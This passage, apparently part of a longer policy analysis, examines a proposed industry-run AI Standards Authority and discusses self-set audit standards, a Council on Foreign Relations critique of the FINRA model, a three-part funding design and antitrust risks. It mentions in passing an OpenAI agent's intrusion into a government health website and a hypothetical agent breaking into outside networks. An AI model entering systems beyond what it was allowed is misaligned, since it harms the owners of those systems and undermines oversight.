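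The statement names no outside standard for the auditors to apply. It mentions only the companies' own standards and does not specify whether all six will share the same minimum. Those standards are due a month after the auditors, so a company could hire its auditor before writing down what the auditor will check.

Auditing a company only against its own standard limits what the audit can find. Suppose the standard requires the company to record everything its AI agents do on outside networks, but does not require anyone to stop an agent that breaks in somewhere. The company would pass the audit if its records were complete. An auditor who applied a common standard, or who was free to criticise the company's own, could report that the control was too weak.

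The company also chooses and pays its auditor, though California's new laws set some conflict-of-interest rules for the auditors and verifiers they cover. The independent board committee may ask harder questions than managers would, but its members are still directors of the company under review.

The Standards Authority plans to write standards and certify auditors, so it could eventually provide what the accord lacks. But it would come too late for the first auditor appointments, and three of the six companies that hire auditors would have founded the body that certifies those auditors.

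### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

The most detailed criticism of the FINRA model dates from 23 July, when federal oversight still looked likely. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen had been the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at NIST, the US standards agency. All three thought that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable choice, but that five design problems could ruin it.

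The three authors first discussed funding. Before the financial crisis of 2008, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. An examiner funded by the lab it examines has a similar incentive to be lenient. FINRA relies on its public governors to offset industry's influence, but the authors warned of "composition drift" on such a board.

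The comparison with rating agencies holds only in part. Bond issuers could shop around among competing agencies, whereas a single authority would not lose business to a more lenient rival. This gives Hassabis's design an advantage over the verifiers in California and in the FRONTIER Act. But a single voluntary authority can still lose its funders, and if only a few labs pay for it, a threat by any one of them to leave is serious.

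The proposed authority would face a security problem that FINRA has never had. Tests of a frontier model may reveal, for example, a new way to attack a power grid, and the authority's early access to every leading model would make it an obvious target for spies. It could become an extension of the intelligence agencies, without their legal safeguards, if it worked too closely with them, but if it kept too far away, it might fail to examine dangerous abilities that an adversary would then discover first.

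Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also doubted that other governments would accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. A later announcement by Australia gives this view some support. On 10 November its government said it would legislate its own compulsory standards for frontier AI, with a new regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). On the same day it published the findings of a review into an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website, so its reasons went well beyond who funds an American standards body. TechCentral similarly pointed out that Hassabis's plan offered African countries no say in a body that would affect which models reach them.

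The fourth concern was access. Labs now decide whether outsiders can test their models, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so an independent body could examine only what a lab chose to show it. Also, most people who know how to test frontier models work in the private sector.

The science of measuring AI models is weak. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and developers may change a model after it has been certified. A body that required models to pass a test could therefore give unreliable results legal force.

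Without federal oversight, drift would be harder to correct because no agency could reject a change in the board's composition. Handling secret information would also be harder, since a private body has no authority of its own to classify information or clear its staff. Access might improve at first because the labs are less likely to resist a body they run, but they could also withdraw that access more easily.

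### Dividing the work among three kinds of organisation

To deal with the conflict over money, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide the work. Only money from outside the industry would fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. The suggested pairing is RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that specialises in civil rights.

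A lab could then fund the tools without paying the people who set the pass mark or those who decide whether a model has reached it. The separation would be incomplete, because whoever builds the tools affects what evaluators can measure easily, and a specification is of little use if the tools cannot test for it. If the labs paid for excellent tools to test hacking skills and poor ones to test deception, evaluations would probably cover hacking better than deception.

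The proposal also leaves open who would supply the neutral funding for specifications. Government is an obvious candidate, but an administration that has avoided compulsory rules may not want to pay for specifications, and charities with an interest in AI have their own views about it.

Several of their other remedies would be easier to adopt:

- Labs would commit money and access together for several years, including access to models that they use only internally, so that neither could quietly lapse.
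- A small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence about threats without writing the tests. Ratings would be public, detailed findings would go to the lab concerned, and the most dangerous details would be classified.
- Evaluators would have stable careers, and conflict rules would discourage them from treating the job as a step towards employment at a lab.
- Allied governments and public-interest organisations would have reserved seats, with protected funding for tests of matters such as privacy.

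The recommendation on measurement is more doubtful. It is to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model's result on a single test, because models change so fast. This avoids giving too much weight to an outdated test, but it has the usual weakness of management standards. Continuous monitoring would help only if somebody specified what to look for and what had to happen afterwards.

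The paper also called for a small coalition, including a civil-society organisation and measurement experts, to draft the design with the labs and the government. Nguyen repeated on a Lawfare podcast that evaluation needs more voices from outside the labs and governments. According to the September reports, which mention no such coalition, the three companies are designing the authority through their own working group.

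### The labs' case for going ahead

The labs' best argument is that nobody else is about to set common standards for frontier AI. Tam reports in *United States* that in late November several federal bills would have required audits or pre-release tests, but none had become law, and the administration still largely preferred voluntary safeguards. Critics of the authority therefore have to compare it, for now, with having no common standard. Mueller and Yoo ask the same of critics of private standards in general.

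Speed is another argument for it. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI may change beyond recognition. Lehane wrote that the greater risk was "waiting too long" to take a first step. Europe's slow progress on AI standards partly supports their argument, although some of the delay came from the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. Three labs working alone could avoid such disputes, but they might adopt an inadequate standard.

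The labs' staff also have the expertise to bring out a model's abilities, and Amodei concedes to critics of regulation that officials often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. This is a strong reason to have the labs' engineers help design tests, but a weak reason to let the labs appoint the board or decide how much risk is acceptable. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the policy group ARI, shows one way to separate these roles. A federal regulator would set the standards, drawing on industry practice. The plan would cover only a few well-resourced developers and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

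A voluntary authority could help or hinder such a law. NERC offers a hopeful precedent, because its standards were voluntary before Congress made them compulsory. If an AI authority had working tests, Congress could similarly build on them. But Congress acted on electricity only after a major blackout, and companies that already have a private body can tell legislators that the problem is being handled. Lehane says OpenAI wants legislation, and he has asked Congress to act before it adjourns.

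### The antitrust question

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, so an agreement among them on when to release a model, or how fast to improve it, could break US antitrust law. In September Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let frontier labs coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", in which the leading companies use the rules to keep rivals out.

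The antitrust risk depends on what the authority does. A shared method of testing for biological dangers restricts competition very little. The 2004 law that AMTSO invoked against NSS Labs also gives some protection to standards bodies that meet its procedural requirements, including a balance of interests. An authority that three companies run for themselves would have trouble showing that balance, so they have a legal reason to admit competitors, customers and public-interest groups.

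A joint slowdown is much riskier. Agreements between competitors to hold back a product are normally highly suspect under antitrust law, even if the motive is safety, and a law about writing standards probably would not cover them. Each lab could slow down on its own, but it would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

Without a federal agency overseeing it, a body run by the labs could not expect the immunity from private damages claims that FINRA has. If Congress did grant a waiver, it could require in return that an agency approve the authority's rules, which would restore some of the federal oversight that the September plan left out.
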